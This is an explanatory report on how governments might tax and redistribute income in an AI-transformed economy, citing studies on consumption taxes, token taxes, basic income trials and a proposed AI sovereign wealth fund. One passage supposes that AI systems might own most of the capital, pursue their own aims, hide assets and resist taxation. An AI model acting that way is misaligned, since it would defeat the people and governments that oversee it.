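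| Large permanent job losses | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

Despite fears of a budget squeeze, debt ends up lower than forecast in every scenario, mostly because spending fails to keep up with the economy. In the first scenario, this accounts for 30 of the 39 points of improvement, and higher revenue relative to output accounts for only 2. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. Spending that Congress sets each year, such as defence and research, falls from 6.1% to 4.5% of output. Congress has usually kept such spending roughly stable relative to output, so Dynan and colleagues consider the improvement partly illusory. They also leave out any new help for people who lose their jobs.

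The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second, yet debt is no lower, because all the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues assume this income is taxed at an average of 15%. To get this figure, they assume that half of it comes from ordinary new investments, taxed at about 10%, and half from sources taxed at the 28% rate, then subtract some for evasion. If the same rich households received the money as a mixture of wages and capital income, they would pay 25.9%, and debt would be 45 points lower, at 81% of output.

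In other estimates, job losses also reduce the gains. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) reports that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve expect AI to save the government up to $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could cancel more than half of this. *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (Axios, 2026) describes scenarios from Yale's Budget Lab in which debt levels off relative to output if productivity grows fast without mass unemployment. The benefit is smaller if many people lose their jobs and the government supports them.

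In all of these scenarios most people still work. AGI could reduce labour's share of income much further.

### The most that a tax on wages can raise

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much a government could raise from wages as capital takes over. Suppose output is

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is capital's share of income. Workers together earn (1 − α)Y, so a tax at rate τ raises τ(1 − α)Y. A higher rate also makes people work less. If L is proportional to (1 − τ)^ε, where ε measures how strongly people respond, then output is proportional to (1 − τ)^(ε(1−α)), and revenue is proportional to

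τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1−α))

This is highest when τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the revenue as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in the after-tax wage makes people work about 5% less. This value gives the following limits.

| Capital's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
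| One third, roughly as today | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

American governments collect about 25% of output in taxes. With these numbers, a tax on wages could no longer raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%. Long before then, the necessary rate would be higher than any government would want. At today's capital share, a 75% tax on wages would shrink output by 37%, even if the amount of capital stayed the same.

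The formula gives a share of output, not an amount of money. If the economy grew much larger, a shrinking share might still pay for today's services, but it would not be enough to replace most people's wages.

### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming, and a tax on consumption should become the main source of revenue. People pay this tax when they spend money, whether they earned it as a nurse or by owning a robot company.

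A constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages plus a one-time tax at that same rate on existing wealth. At 25%, a $1,000 product costs $1,250, and a fifth of what the buyer pays goes to the government. The tax does not discourage saving. Someone with $1,250 earning 5% a year can buy $1,000 worth of goods today or $1,050 worth next year, so waiting still earns 5%. A 40% tax on investment income would reduce that return to 3%.

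Korinek and Lockwood roughly calculate that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace every American tax. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so the tax alone would hit them harder, but equal payments to everyone can reverse this. At a 25% rate, a person who buys $20,000 worth of goods pays $5,000 in tax, and one who buys $400,000 worth pays $100,000. If each gets $10,000 back, the first is $5,000 better off.

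In an economy without wages, the consumption tax rate could in theory rise without limit, but in practice people would avoid the tax by trading for cash or doing more for themselves, such as cooking at home instead of eating out. Korinek and Lockwood would then add a tax on ordinary investment income, even though it discourages saving.

Their argument against taxing such income earlier depends on strong assumptions, including that people's earning ability does not change over time and that everyone can borrow. A displaced worker with no savings and no access to credit would gain nothing from a higher return on saving, and would pay more in the shops. The economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez reach a different conclusion, and have recommended taxing investment income without exempting the ordinary return.

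Consumption taxes also apply to a fortune only when somebody spends it. This is partly an advantage, as Dynan and colleagues point out, because a government can wait until AI has produced extraordinary gains and still tax most of them. But the owners keep the political influence that comes with wealth until they spend the money. An unexpected increase in these taxes would also hit retired people who already paid income tax on their savings and would pay again when they spent them.

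### Why some profits are cheaper to tax than others

A normal return is the minimum investors require to make an investment, and a rent is anything above it. Suppose investors require 8% a year. A company with few rivals can build a data centre for $100 million that earns $20 million a year, and a second one for the same price that earns $9 million. A 50% tax on all of this income would leave $10 million from the first and $4.5 million from the second, so the company would not build the second. A 50% tax on rents would take $6 million from the first and $0.5 million from the second, leaving $14 million and $8.5 million, so the company would still build both.

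A government can tax rents without calculating them if it lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but not the interest on their loans. At a rate of 50%, the second data centre would save the company $50 million in tax when it was built. The company would then have invested only $50 million and would keep $4.5 million a year after tax, which is still a 9% return.

This works only if the government also pays its half of failed investments. A start-up without profits has no tax bill to reduce, so it would need a refund. A lucky return can also be mistaken for a rent. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of ten AI start-ups, nine fail and the tenth ends up worth $110 million. The investors made eleven times their investment in the winner, but only 10% overall. If a windfall tax took most of the winner's gain and ignored the losses, they would not fund more start-ups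 like these.

Land is the easiest source of rent to tax, because its owner cannot make less of it. Korinek and Lockwood also list radio frequencies, satellite orbits, mineral deposits and some unique collections of data as sources of rent. Taxes on such rents would raise little today compared with taxes on wages, but they would matter more as capital's share of income grew, especially if a few AI companies earned monopoly profits. Under some proposals, AI companies would pay in shares instead of money.

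Governments could also raise more from existing taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal by the law professor Zachary Liscow to restore higher rates on top incomes and corporate profits, and to end the rule that cancels the tax on a person's investment gains when she dies. They also cite research showing that from 2023 to 2025 California's billionaires paid individual income tax equal to about 0.2% of their wealth a year. The higher taxes would fall partly on normal returns, which would discourage some investment.

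### If AI controlled most of the capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, either AI systems own most of the capital and use it for their own purposes, or a few owners have everything they want and reinvest the rest. Little of the output is then sold to consumers, so a sales tax would miss most of it. The government has to tax the capital itself, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting a growing tree.

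Suppose the capital would grow by a factor g each year, and the government takes a share τ of it for people to live on. The capital then grows by (1 − τ)g. If people value consumption logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same to them, and give next year's well-being β times the weight of this year's, the government should choose τ to maximise

ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

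The first term is the benefit of taking more now and the second is the cost of slower growth. The best rate is

τ = 1 − β

With β at 0.96, this comes to 4%, whatever the growth rate. The rate applies to the whole capital stock, not just the income from it. If $100 of capital grows to $120, the government takes $4.80, about a quarter of the $20 gain.

The result depends on how people feel about growing richer. If they expect to be much better off later, they may want more of the money now. Under a common alternative assumption, with the same 20% growth, the best rate is about 11%, which takes nearly two-thirds of the gain.

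The model also assumes that the AI pays the tax. It assumes the AI cannot hide its capital or resist, and that the share it spends on its own aims does not change with the tax rate. Since the AI would control nearly all the resources in the economy, this is a much bigger assumption than the choice between 4% and 11%. Corporate taxes are a partial precedent, because companies are also legal entities that are not people, but people run companies and courts can send those people to prison.

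### Taxes on tokens, robots and computing

Several proposals would tax AI more directly, such as by taxing tokens or compute. A token is the unit of text or other data that an AI model processes, often part of a word, and developers usually charge businesses by the token. "Compute" means the chips that run the models or the calculations those chips perform.

| Tax | What officials measure | Who pays first | Ways to avoid it |
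| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token tax | Tokens processed, or the price charged for them | The company that sells access to the model | Report fewer tokens, or run an openly available model on one's own chips |
| Robot tax | The number of robots, or what they can do | The robot's owner | Redesign machines to fall outside the legal definition, or produce abroad |
| Compute tax | Chips owned, or calculations performed | The owner of the data centre | Build abroad, or write software that needs fewer calculations |

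The companies that pay first would pass on some of the cost to their customers, as importers do with tariffs.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the fullest case for token taxes. They argue that governments could enforce such a tax through the cloud companies whose chips run the models, and that the money would go to the country where the customers are. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that charged $1 for tokens would pay 10 cents. The cloud company would check the number of tokens against its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a typical amount for that model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produced its output.

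Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two checks do not work yet. The same text can correspond to different numbers of tokens, and many models process "reasoning" tokens that the customer never sees. For now, the tax would need inspections, which companies would resist to protect their secrets. This weakens the claim that the tax is easy to enforce. Taxing a percentage of the bill would be simpler, since the tax office could check invoices instead of counting tokens. But that is an ordinary sales tax, and it would still miss companies that run models on their own chips.

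Who pays a tax on AI matters more than how AI use is counted. In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax only AI that people buy for themselves. Suppose a company can do a job with an AI service for $1,200 or with the next-best method for $1,250. A 10% tax would raise the price of the AI service to $1,320, so the company would choose the other method, waste $50 and pay no tax. Irwin and colleagues accept this reasoning and would exempt business use.

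With the exemption, the insurer would pay no token tax on the service that replaced the claims handler. The exemption would also leave a small tax base. Windfall Trust reports an estimate that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from software that connects to its models rather than from subscriptions, and much of that revenue probably comes from businesses. Irwin and colleagues describe a robot tax as a way to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but a token tax with this exemption could not do that.

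A tax on business use of AI could slow automation, which may be worthwhile for a limited time, based on the models in the previous section. It is a poor source of permanent revenue, because the better it works at keeping people in their jobs, the less it collects. A broad consumption tax that included AI subscriptions would be a better source of revenue than a special tax on tokens.

Similar reasoning applies to robots and computing. A tax on a household's robot cleaning service is a consumption tax, but an annual tax on a factory's robots or a data centre's chips discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore leave taxes on robots and chips mainly to the second stage.

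Irwin and colleagues prefer counting tokens to counting calculations. If a developer halves the calculations needed to write 1,000 tokens of code, a compute tax on the job falls by half, while a token tax stays the same. But tokens are also a poor measure of value. Windfall Trust notes that AI agents use more tokens per request without necessarily getting more work done, and a sentence in one language may need more tokens than the same sentence in another. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that governments can register and inspect.

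### Taxing the workers who gain

For some time, AI may raise some people's pay while lowering others'. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model a tax on the winners that would leave the losers no worse off. In their model, some workers, such as translators and customer service staff, compete with AI, while others, such as AI engineers, build it and can also work elsewhere. As AI gets cheaper, the first group's pay falls and the second group's pay rises faster than the economy grows.

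In the simplest version of the model, the groups are equally large, only the engineers build AI, and both groups earn 100 when companies start using it.

| AI's productivity, compared with the start | Pay of workers who compete with AI | Pay of engineers | Tax on engineers that makes up the losers' loss | Tax on engineers that gives both groups equal incomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
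| 4 times | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 times | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 times | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |

When AI is four times as productive, the people who lose out need 50, a quarter of the engineers' pay, to get back to where they started. Later they need 90, but this is only 9% of the engineers' pay, which has risen to 1,000. The tax rate needed to compensate them fully therefore rises at first and then falls. If the aim is to share the gains equally, the rate has to keep rising because the gap in pay keeps growing.

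If one company has a monopoly on AI, it charges more and sells less. This slows the loss of wages but leaves the country poorer. A tax on the monopoly's profits could eventually cover the workers' losses by itself. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, the profits are large enough only once AI is nearly six times as productive as when companies began to use it. A government that planned to pay for compensation entirely from AI companies' profits might therefore have too little money in the early years.

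The model assumes that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, but engineers might work less or move abroad. The model also assigns all income to workers, so it leaves out the shift from wages to capital. Jackson and Kanik suggest that governments could place a similar tax on the owners of other things AI needs, such as energy, land and specialised chips. That would be essential with AGI, because AI that could also do the engineers' work would drive down their pay too.

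### Selling permits for computing and robots

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much larger source of revenue. The group, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Under the plan, governments would limit the number of chips and robots, auction permits for them and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds, according to the summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

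If the government limits the number of robots, it can sell permits to own them and so collect the extra profit that the limit creates. If a robot costs $50,000 to build and will earn its owner $250,000, companies will bid up to $200,000 for a permit. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes about that price from Plan A for 2032, when the American limit is 80 million robots. The plan lets the number of robots quadruple each year, so 60 million of the 80 million could be new. If each new robot needed a $200,000 permit, the sale would raise $12 trillion, more than a third of America's current annual output.

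Such revenue depends on the plan's forecast of 50% economic growth in 2032. According to Windfall Trust, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts the forecast and doubts that permits for data centres alone could pay for a larger welfare state. He also thinks central control over computing and research would leave too little room for experiment. The reviewer of Plan A considers $200,000 too low given the plan's own assumptions. A higher figure would raise more revenue per robot, but the reviewer expects the limit to slow growth considerably.

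Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries that if countries held back AI software while they kept adding chips, a collapse of the agreement could set off a much faster burst of progress than if they had never made it. The permits would also lose most of their value, because nobody would pay for permits that rivals no longer needed. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI is more favourable and calls Plan A the most pro-growth plan anyone has spelled out in detail.

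Selling permits makes most sense if a government wants to limit AI anyway, for safety or to give workers time to adjust. Restricting useful machines only to raise money would be wasteful, because the country would lose what those machines could have produced.

### Capital that can move abroad

If a country raises its tax on data centres, companies may build new ones elsewhere. Dynan and colleagues warn that unless governments coordinate, higher taxes on capital will raise less money and do more damage to growth.

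Companies can also move profits without moving machines. Suppose an AI company earns $100 million at home, where the tax rate is 21%, and transfers its model to a subsidiary in a country with a rate of 5%. If the subsidiary charges the parent $80 million a year to use the model, the home country collects $4.2 million instead of $21 million. Tax authorities challenge prices like this, but they struggle to determine a fair price for using a unique AI model.

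Customers and land are much harder to move. A consumption tax is the same whether the AI runs in Texas or Iceland, so countries without AI companies can also collect some revenue. But powerful governments may object. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the digital services of American companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a large group of countries, such as the European Union, could resist such pressure better than one country alone.

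People could also avoid consumption taxes, because an owner could build a fortune in a country with low taxes on capital and then retire to one with low taxes on spending. But consumption taxes depend less on foreign cooperation than capital taxes do, and many countries already have a value-added tax that could raise more of their revenue. The United States has no national value-added tax. Korinek and Lockwood recommend strengthening the systems for taxing consumption before wages shrink.

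## Should support come as cash, services or capital?

Cash is the quickest way to replace lost wages. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about a tenth of today's national output. In cash trials, recipients worked slightly less or changed the kind of work they did, but no trial has tested a permanent national payment. Services are better for needs that vary widely from person to person, such as medical care. Shares and other capital take longer to produce a useful income, but they give people more say over the companies that would earn most of the money.

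### Control over capital

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens, assuming all cost the same share of national income. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work or means test. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or dividends. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives each person assets, such as shares, that pay an income.

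| Form of support | What people receive | How they can influence companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of capital | Not at all |
| UBI | Cash from the government | By voting for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from the state | Also through the state's votes as a shareholder |
| UBC | Their own shares | Also through their own votes as shareholders |

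Shareholders still receive dividends if a company moves abroad, but a government that relies on taxes may lose the revenue. The order is not strict, because one large state fund might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders could. To show how far the idea could go, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens switches that shut down the machines they own, which would work like a strike. They acknowledge the immense risks of doing this.

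The case for cash is that people know what they need. Suppose the government offers the claims handler in the earlier example either $12,000 in cash or $12,000 in shares that she may not sell. The cash would cover eight months of her mortgage, or she could buy shares with it if she preferred them. The restricted shares would pay $480 a year at a 4% return. She would need $300,000 in shares to receive $12,000 every year, nearly as much as Norway's fund holds per citizen.

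Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway. People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, because a few people who controlled most of the machines could gain too much political power. Finally, a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, and can manage the money more cheaply.

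The political reason matters most in an economy with AGI. A person who sells her shares to pay for a holiday has little reason to consider that the sale makes ownership slightly more concentrated. Rules against selling would prevent this, but they would also stop the handler from selling her shares to save her house. A government could avoid the conflict by paying cash for immediate needs while building up shared capital for later.

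### What a basic income would cost

Andrew Yang campaigned for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every American adult, as Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the payments would cost

270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

Annual output is roughly $32 trillion. The table compares Yang's payment with one that would match the claims handler's take-home pay.

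| Monthly payment per adult | Cost per year | Share of today's output | Share if output doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 5% |
| $3,600 | $11.7 trillion | 36% | 18% |

The last column assumes that prices, the population and the payment stay the same. If the payment rose in line with output, it would always cost 10% or 36% of output. With a fixed payment, recipients would fall further behind the owners of capital, even though the payment would still buy as much.

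These are gross costs. If a flat 10% tax on all income paid for the $1,000, a worker earning $60,000 would pay $6,000 and receive $12,000, and someone with an income of $120,000 would break even. Much of the $3.2 trillion would therefore go back to the people who paid it, but the higher tax rate could still discourage work and investment.

The smaller payment is below the official poverty line of about $16,000 a year for a person living alone. The New Republic points out that basic income experiments usually pay no more than about $1,000 a month, too little to replace work. The larger payment would replace the handler's salary, but at today's output it would cost more than all American taxes now raise.

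Philip Luck, an economist at the think tank CSIS, would rather give the money to those who need it most, according to Business Insider's *Tech Organizers Are Piloting a Basic Income Program for AI Job Losses* (2026). Paying $1,000 a month to only a tenth of adults would cost 1% of output. But officials would have to check people's incomes, and recipients would lose some of the money as they earned more. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, conclude that targeting makes sense while most people can live on wages, but its advantage shrinks once nearly everybody needs support. Marinescu's proposed income guarantee would start as a small universal payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector, and grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. It would cost little at first, and the government would already have a way to pay everyone if it had to raise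 the payments.

### What happened when people received cash

More than 250 guaranteed-income pilots have run in the United States over the past decade, according to Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). One of the largest payments came from OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on that trial, which enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with an average household income of about $29,900. A randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and the rest received $50 a month.

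The larger payment reduced the share of people working or looking for work by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Recipients' own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, which left it 72 cents better off.

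Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the number who earned a degree or started a business did not clearly increase. According to the OpenResearch report that Futurism quotes, stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these improvements faded in the second and third.

The payments worked better as replacement income than as a way to improve careers or bring lasting gains in mental health. Households spent more, and Vivalt and colleagues calculate that recipients' taxes fell only modestly. Business Insider reports that Altman himself no longer thinks UBI is a good plan.

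The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in Kenya. *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, a summary of its first two years, describes three kinds of payment to people in poor villages. Some received $22.50 a month, promised for 12 years, some received the same monthly amount for two years, and others received $500 at once. For comparison, Kenya's extreme poverty line was about $400 a year.

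*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that villages with a long-term basic income had more businesses and higher profits than villages without payments. People did not work less overall, but many moved from paid jobs to self-employment. According to OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), people who received a lump sum opened more businesses and earned more from them than people paid monthly, even for 12 years.

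The lump sums may have worked better because $500 can buy a sewing machine or stock for a shop, and saving that much from $22.50 a month is hard. The result supports giving people capital where small businesses have room to grow. It is weaker evidence for doing so in an economy with AGI, where new businesses would have to compete with machines.

### Trials for workers affected by AI

In March 2026, two American non-profit groups began a pilot called the AI Dividend to give $1,000 a month to people who had lost work or opportunities because of AI. Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* reports that the organisers had an initial $300,000, enough to support 25 people for a year or 50 people for six months. They hoped to distribute $3 million by the end of the year with help from AI companies.

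Participants also receive training and help finding a job. One of them, a former lorry driver who had struggled to find work in technology, is building a chatbot to guide newly unemployed people. The payments last six to twelve months and go only to selected workers, so the organisers do not call them UBI. BIEN (2026), an international network that promotes basic income, agrees that the programme does not meet its definition. The pilot can show whether the payments reach displaced workers and how they use the money, but with at most 50 participants it cannot reliably measure the effect on employment.

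Google helped fund other pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, which paid about $1,300 a month for a year and were not limited to people displaced by AI. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), the reporter Eli Tan describes a mother at community college who used the money to support her small son, and later her mother and sister. Other parents took their children to a birthday party at an amusement park for the first time. These stories show how the money helped particular families, but not how many people it helped or for how long.

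### What a small trial cannot show

Americans in the OpenResearch trial knew that their payments would end after three years. Giving up a career at 35 for three years of support would be a large risk, so a permanent payment might reduce work more than the trial did. Expectations mattered in Kenya, where Banerjee and colleagues found that people promised 12 years of payments expanded their businesses more than people who expected only two, although both groups had received the same amount so far.

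A national payment could also change prices. Suppose a town has 1,000 tenants and 1,000 flats. If ten tenants receive an extra $1,000 a month, landlords have little reason to raise rents across the town, because the other 990 tenants cannot pay more. If all 1,000 receive the money, many will bid for better flats, and rents will rise until builders add more. The taxes that fund the payments would offset some of the increase by reducing what other people can spend. Food and clothing prices should rise less than rents, because companies can produce more food and clothing.

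The Kenyan trial covered whole villages, so it can measure some of these effects. *Early findings from the world’s largest UBI study* reports no change in consumer prices at nearby markets, but concedes that the estimates were not precise enough to rule one out. Separately, GiveDirectly made one-time payments of $1,000 to each of 10,500 poor Kenyan households. Blair, writing for the charity, reports that this led to 2.5 times as much economic growth without causing inflation. But donors funded both programmes, whereas a national basic income would have to take most of its money from people in the same economy.

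Wages could rise or fall. They rose in the Kenyan villages because so many people left paid jobs to start businesses, according to *For Years Now, GiveDirectly has been Conducting the World's Largest Test*. Korinek and Juelfs also expect a generous payment to help workers demand better pay and conditions, because they could afford to refuse bad jobs. But if AI could do those jobs cheaply, employers would buy AI instead of raising wages.

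No experiment of this kind can show how politics would change the payment either, because participants cannot vote for a larger one and nobody can campaign to abolish it and cut taxes. Alaska has paid a permanent dividend for decades, but it came to $1,606 in 2019, far too little to live on.

### Services and the existing welfare state

Universal basic services would give everyone free access to what they need to live. Trammell and Ho describe them as a Nordic welfare state that also provides food and housing.

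Services work better than cash when a few people need much more than others. Suppose one person in 100 needs medical treatment that costs $200,000. If the government gives everyone $2,000 in cash, 99 people receive money they don't need for treatment, and the patient is still $198,000 short. If it spends the same money on treatment for whoever falls ill, it can pay the whole bill. Private insurance can also spread this risk, but insurers may refuse people who are already ill unless the law stops them.

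Most people need similar amounts of food but like different things, so cash usually serves them better than a fixed parcel. The case for cash is less clear for housing, because a public flat protects a tenant from rising rents but may tie her to a town without jobs. Services also have to be good enough to use, since people who dislike a public clinic cannot spend their share of its budget elsewhere. A sensible mix would therefore start with free health care and education and use cash for most everyday spending.

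In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Matt Bruenig (2026) argues that AI creates no new kind of distribution problem and that countries already know how to support the people it harms. Economies pay people for work and for owning capital, but children, pensioners, carers and many others have little of either. Americans already go from having a job to having none more than 60 million times a year. Bruenig favours generous unemployment benefits, along with child allowances, child care, education and health care that do not depend on having a job. To limit wealth inequality, he would use targeted corporate taxes and more public ownership.

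Bruenig also doubts that a few AI companies will take most of the national income. Customers can easily switch between hundreds of models, many of which they can run for free on their own computers. Open models are some months behind the best ones, but they limit what developers can charge for ordinary tasks. He suggests that AI could also make pay more equal by reducing the extra pay that office skills earn.

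Bruenig's argument is persuasive about the tools, because a child allowance works the same way whether a parent lost her job to AI or to a recession, and governments have decades of experience with such payments. It is less convincing about scale, because most of those 60 million job losses end in another job, often within months, and wages fund much of today's welfare state. Cheap AI models would limit developers' profits but also make workers cheaper to replace, and the savings could still go to the owners of other companies. To follow Bruenig's plan, the United States would also have to build much of the welfare state he describes.

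### What work gives besides pay

Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports "mechanisms such as universal basic income" if AI lowers the demand for labour more permanently (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI*). But according to Gizmodo, he has also called UBI "better than nothing" and said he would prefer a society in which everyone can contribute.

Work can give people a daily routine, company and a sense of purpose, and some people value these things far more than others. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2022 Gallup report that found about 65% of American employees were not engaged in their work. If the claims handler dislikes her job so much that she would pay $800 a month to be free of it, $2,800 a month in cash would fully compensate her for losing the job and its $3,600 in take-home pay. If she enjoys it and values it at $500 a month beyond her pay, she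 would need $4,100. If her job is central to her life, there might be no amount that is enough.

Workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs also lost pay, so their higher death rates are not a measure of how much the work itself matters. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and pay in a 2022 study of 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some were given paid work, and others were given the same amount of money without working. Work improved their mental well-being substantially more than cash alone, and 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay. This is strong evidence that work can matter for its own sake, although people in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill their days.

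Some of the harm of unemployment may come from its stigma. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had not been working before. If few people had jobs, being without one might carry less stigma, but people would still need company and something useful to do.

Korinek and Juelfs argue that these benefits do not by themselves justify making support conditional on work. A person who knows that she enjoys a job can take it while receiving a basic income. The government has a reason to encourage her only if the work benefits other people, for example by making society more stable, or if she misjudges what it does for her. With each benefit measured in dollars per hour and her pay left out, their formula for the best subsidy is

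subsidy = benefit to others + true benefit to her − benefit she expects

Suppose an hour of her work is worth $2 to her neighbours. If she expects $3 worth of enjoyment from that hour but would actually get $5, the subsidy is $4. If she expected $9 worth, she would instead face a $2 tax to discourage her from working too much.

Korinek and Juelfs doubt that a society could agree on such numbers. As machines produce more, Korinek and Juelfs would let people stop working, starting with those who produce little and dislike their jobs. Many welfare systems do the reverse and make people with low earning power work for their benefits. Korinek and Juelfs expect society to eventually find better ways than work to provide company and stability.

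### Guaranteed jobs

In a Blue Rose Research poll of Americans that Bruenig cites, 54% wanted the government to deal with unemployment from AI by creating well-paid jobs, and 17% favoured direct income support.

A job guarantee promises public work to everyone who wants it. In October 2026 Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal guarantee of locally run jobs that pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Representative Greg Casar proposes taxing AI tokens and computing power to pay for a public jobs programme like Franklin Roosevelt's.

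At $25 an hour, a full-time job pays $52,000 a year. If supervision, equipment and payroll taxes add a quarter, each job costs $65,000. Ten million jobs would cost $650 billion a year, which is 2% of output and a fifth of the gross cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month. With 50 million participants, a job guarantee would cost about as much as that basic income. The guarantee is therefore much cheaper while few people need it, and it gives each participant far more, but it becomes more expensive than the basic income if jobs largely disappear. This comparison leaves out the value of what the workers produce.

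At $25 an hour, the public programme would attract some of the many Americans who earn less in private jobs. Their employers would have to raise pay, close or automate. People who cannot work would still need separate support.

In a trial that began in 2020, the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more income, more social contact and a better daily routine, though not better physical health. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, with no sign that other workers lost jobs. But the trial had only a few dozen participants, and there was useful work for them to do.

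If AGI could do that work better, a government could still offer voluntary public jobs on top of a basic income. It might not have to pay $25 an hour, because people would already have money to live on and some would want the jobs for the companionship and routine.

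## Could the public own a share of the AI companies?

A government could hold shares in AI companies for the public or put them in personal accounts. Alaska and Norway have run large public funds for decades. The income from AI shares would be small at first. Owning half of every large American AI company might pay each American about $1,000 a year, while owning 5% of OpenAI would pay each about $9. Shares make more sense as insurance against a future in which AI companies earn a large part of all income, but the public would have to get them before that happened and then keep them.

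### Why shares can work as insurance

A government that promises everyone a fixed income has to find the money even if AI disappoints. AI shares pay little in that case and a lot if AI takes over production. For example, $1,000 worth of AI shares might have a 90% chance of falling to $500 and a 10% chance of rising to $5,500. On average they would be worth what they cost. But if the fall comes when AI disappoints and the rise when it replaces most workers, the claims handler in the earlier example would have $500 if she keeps her job and $5,500 if she loses it.

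A government could buy such shares at the market price, which would insure the public without taking wealth from today's owners. If the companies give the shares away or the government takes them by law, wealth also moves from those owners to the public, and most of the political dispute is about that transfer.

The government's 21% tax on profits already works a little like a 21% shareholding without votes. But shares gain value as soon as investors expect profits, which can be years before there are any profits to tax. Shares can also carry votes, and a company cannot shrink a shareholder's claim by booking its profits in another country.

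A public stake works as insurance only if the public owns part of the companies that make the profits. A fund that held only AI companies would own part of the business that sells the insurer its AI service, but none of the insurer, which saves $5,000 a month by replacing the handler. If competition kept AI cheap, AI companies could lose money while their customers replaced millions of people. A fund invested in the whole stock market would gain whether the profits went to AI companies or to their customers, though it would gain less than an AI-only fund if AI companies took most of them.

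### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other AI hardware, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. That would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but not a company that only uses AI, like the insurer.

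Each company would pay a 50% tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half the company. The company would lose no cash, but each existing share would carry a claim to half as much of the profits. The new shares would have to be in the same classes and proportions as the old ones, so founders who control a company through special voting shares would have to share that control with the fund.

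A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the two could not share directors or lend each other money. Google, for example, would have to separate its AI work from its search engine, which depends on that work.

A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint as many company directors as those votes allowed. The president would nominate the commissioners, no more than four of them from the same party, from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. These majority-party leaders would have to consult senior minority members on five of the seven seats but would not have to follow their advice, although Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan.

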